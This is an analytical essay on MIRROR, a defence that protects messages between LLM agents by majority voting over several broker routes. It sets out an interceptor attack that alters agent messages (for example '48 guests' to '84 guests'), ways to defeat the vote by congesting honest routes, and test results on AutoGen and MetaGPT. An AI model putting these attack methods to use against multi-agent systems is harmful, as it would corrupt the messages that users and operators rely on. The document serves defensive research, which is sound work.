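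From 15 December 2026, *Multi-Perspective Issuance Corroboration* requires issuers to use at least five remote locations, each at least 500 kilometres from the others, and forbids the locations from reusing each other's results. The requirement defines separate locations by distance rather than ownership, which makes sense against an attacker who hijacks routes in one region. But agents that send messages through brokers also need protection from a dishonest company that operates in many regions.

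### Do integrity and availability fail together?

*MIRROR* states that integrity and availability fail at the same threshold. An interceptor that controls fewer than half the routes can neither forge nor block a message, and one that controls more than half can do both. This is true only while every honest route works.

Suppose the interceptor controls two of five routes and one honest route has an ordinary outage. Two routes deliver the digest of "48 guests", two deliver the digest of "84 guests" and one delivers nothing. No digest has three votes, so the receiver blocks the message. The system loses availability but keeps integrity, because the receiver has not accepted the forgery.

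The paper's formal result allows for this by adding the number of routes that fail by themselves, *f*, to the number of hostile ones. Delivery is certain only if

*c* + *f* < *k*/2

while integrity depends on *c* alone. Integrity survives outages because the receiver always counts votes out of five. If it counted only the routes that replied, two honest outages would leave two votes for 84 against one for 48, and the forgery would win.

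An interceptor with two routes can make ordinary outages much more harmful. Suppose each route independently fails to deliver 1 per cent of the time. Without an interceptor, three of the five routes have to fail before the receiver loses a message, which happens about once in 100,000 messages. If the interceptor blocks its two routes, the message gets through only if the other three all work, so the receiver loses

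1 − 0.99³ ≈ 3%

of messages. That is about 3,000 times as many, and more than the 1 per cent it would lose with a single honest route.

Forging a message and blocking one take the same number of routes only because the receiver requires a simple majority. If it required four matching digests out of five, an interceptor would need four routes to forge a message but only two to block one. The certificate rule is similarly strict, since an issuer that uses five remote locations needs at least four of them to confirm the result.

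The software also replaces routes that disagree with the majority, which creates another weakness. It cannot tell a slow honest route from a hostile one, so an interceptor could congest honest routes until the software drops them. If too few honest replacements are available, the interceptor could gain a majority without taking over another route. *MIRROR* suggests dropping a route only when another route reports the same wrong digest, but did not test this rule.

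### What the tests showed

The researchers ran the attack with five routes on multiple-choice and programming tasks, using two frameworks and four topologies. With the defence in place, the attack's success rate was zero in all 24 combinations and on both sets of programming tasks in MetaGPT.

A separate test in AutoGen varied the number of hostile routes from one to five. On the MBPP programming tasks, the attack succeeded 0 per cent of the time with one or two hostile routes and 100 per cent of the time with three or more. The researchers had the interceptor send the same altered message over all its routes to give it the best chance of success, since different versions would have split its vote.

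These results follow from the assumptions. An altered message cannot win if the interceptor has only two of five votes and the software counts correctly. The researchers present the sharp change at three routes as a check that they built the system correctly, because a fault in the counting or in the fixed message form could have let the attack succeed with fewer routes.

The 100 per cent success rate also depends on the agents, because the vote determines only whether the altered message arrives. The undefended attack succeeded less often in CAMEL than in AutoGen on these tasks, so an interceptor with three routes would probably succeed less often there too.

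The tests provide no evidence about whether real routes are independent, because the five routes were parallel requests to the same backend and the researchers chose which copies the interceptor could change. Under the grouping rule in *MIRROR*, the five routes count as one group, which would have no protection if someone took over the backend. The tests also could not show how often honest messages would be blocked because real routes delivered them late or in a slightly different form.

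The defence used no extra model tokens, because it compares digests without asking a model to judge the message. Its main drawback in operation is delay, which the researchers did not measure. The receiver needs matching digests from three routes and a full copy of the text, so two fast routes are not enough. In a chain of agents, this delay would occur at every link.

### When are signatures the better choice?

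*MIRROR* recommends signatures wherever the operator already has a system for managing keys. A signature exposes a changed message even with only one route, and does not depend on most routes being honest. The argument for using several routes instead is that signatures would require independent organisations to issue, store and replace keys for all their agents, and that agents tend to leak what is in their context, which could include keys.

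Keeping the key in ordinary software can prevent the leak. In *Signed but Not Safe*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) signed lists of a user's requirements with a key that no model could read. Changes made in transit never led to a violation of those requirements.

Agents that use several routes still need credentials. Each honest broker has to check who is sending, or a stranger could submit the same forged message to three brokers under the first agent's name and win the vote. The sender would probably need an account and a password or key at each broker. Three brokers can also read the text instead of one, unless the agents encrypt it.

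Like a signature, the vote cannot protect against a compromised sender, which can send "84 guests" over all five routes and produce five matching digests.

Several routes can still help an operator who uses signatures. The receiver can accept any copy with a valid signature, so one honest, working route out of five is enough to deliver the message, whereas a majority vote needs three.
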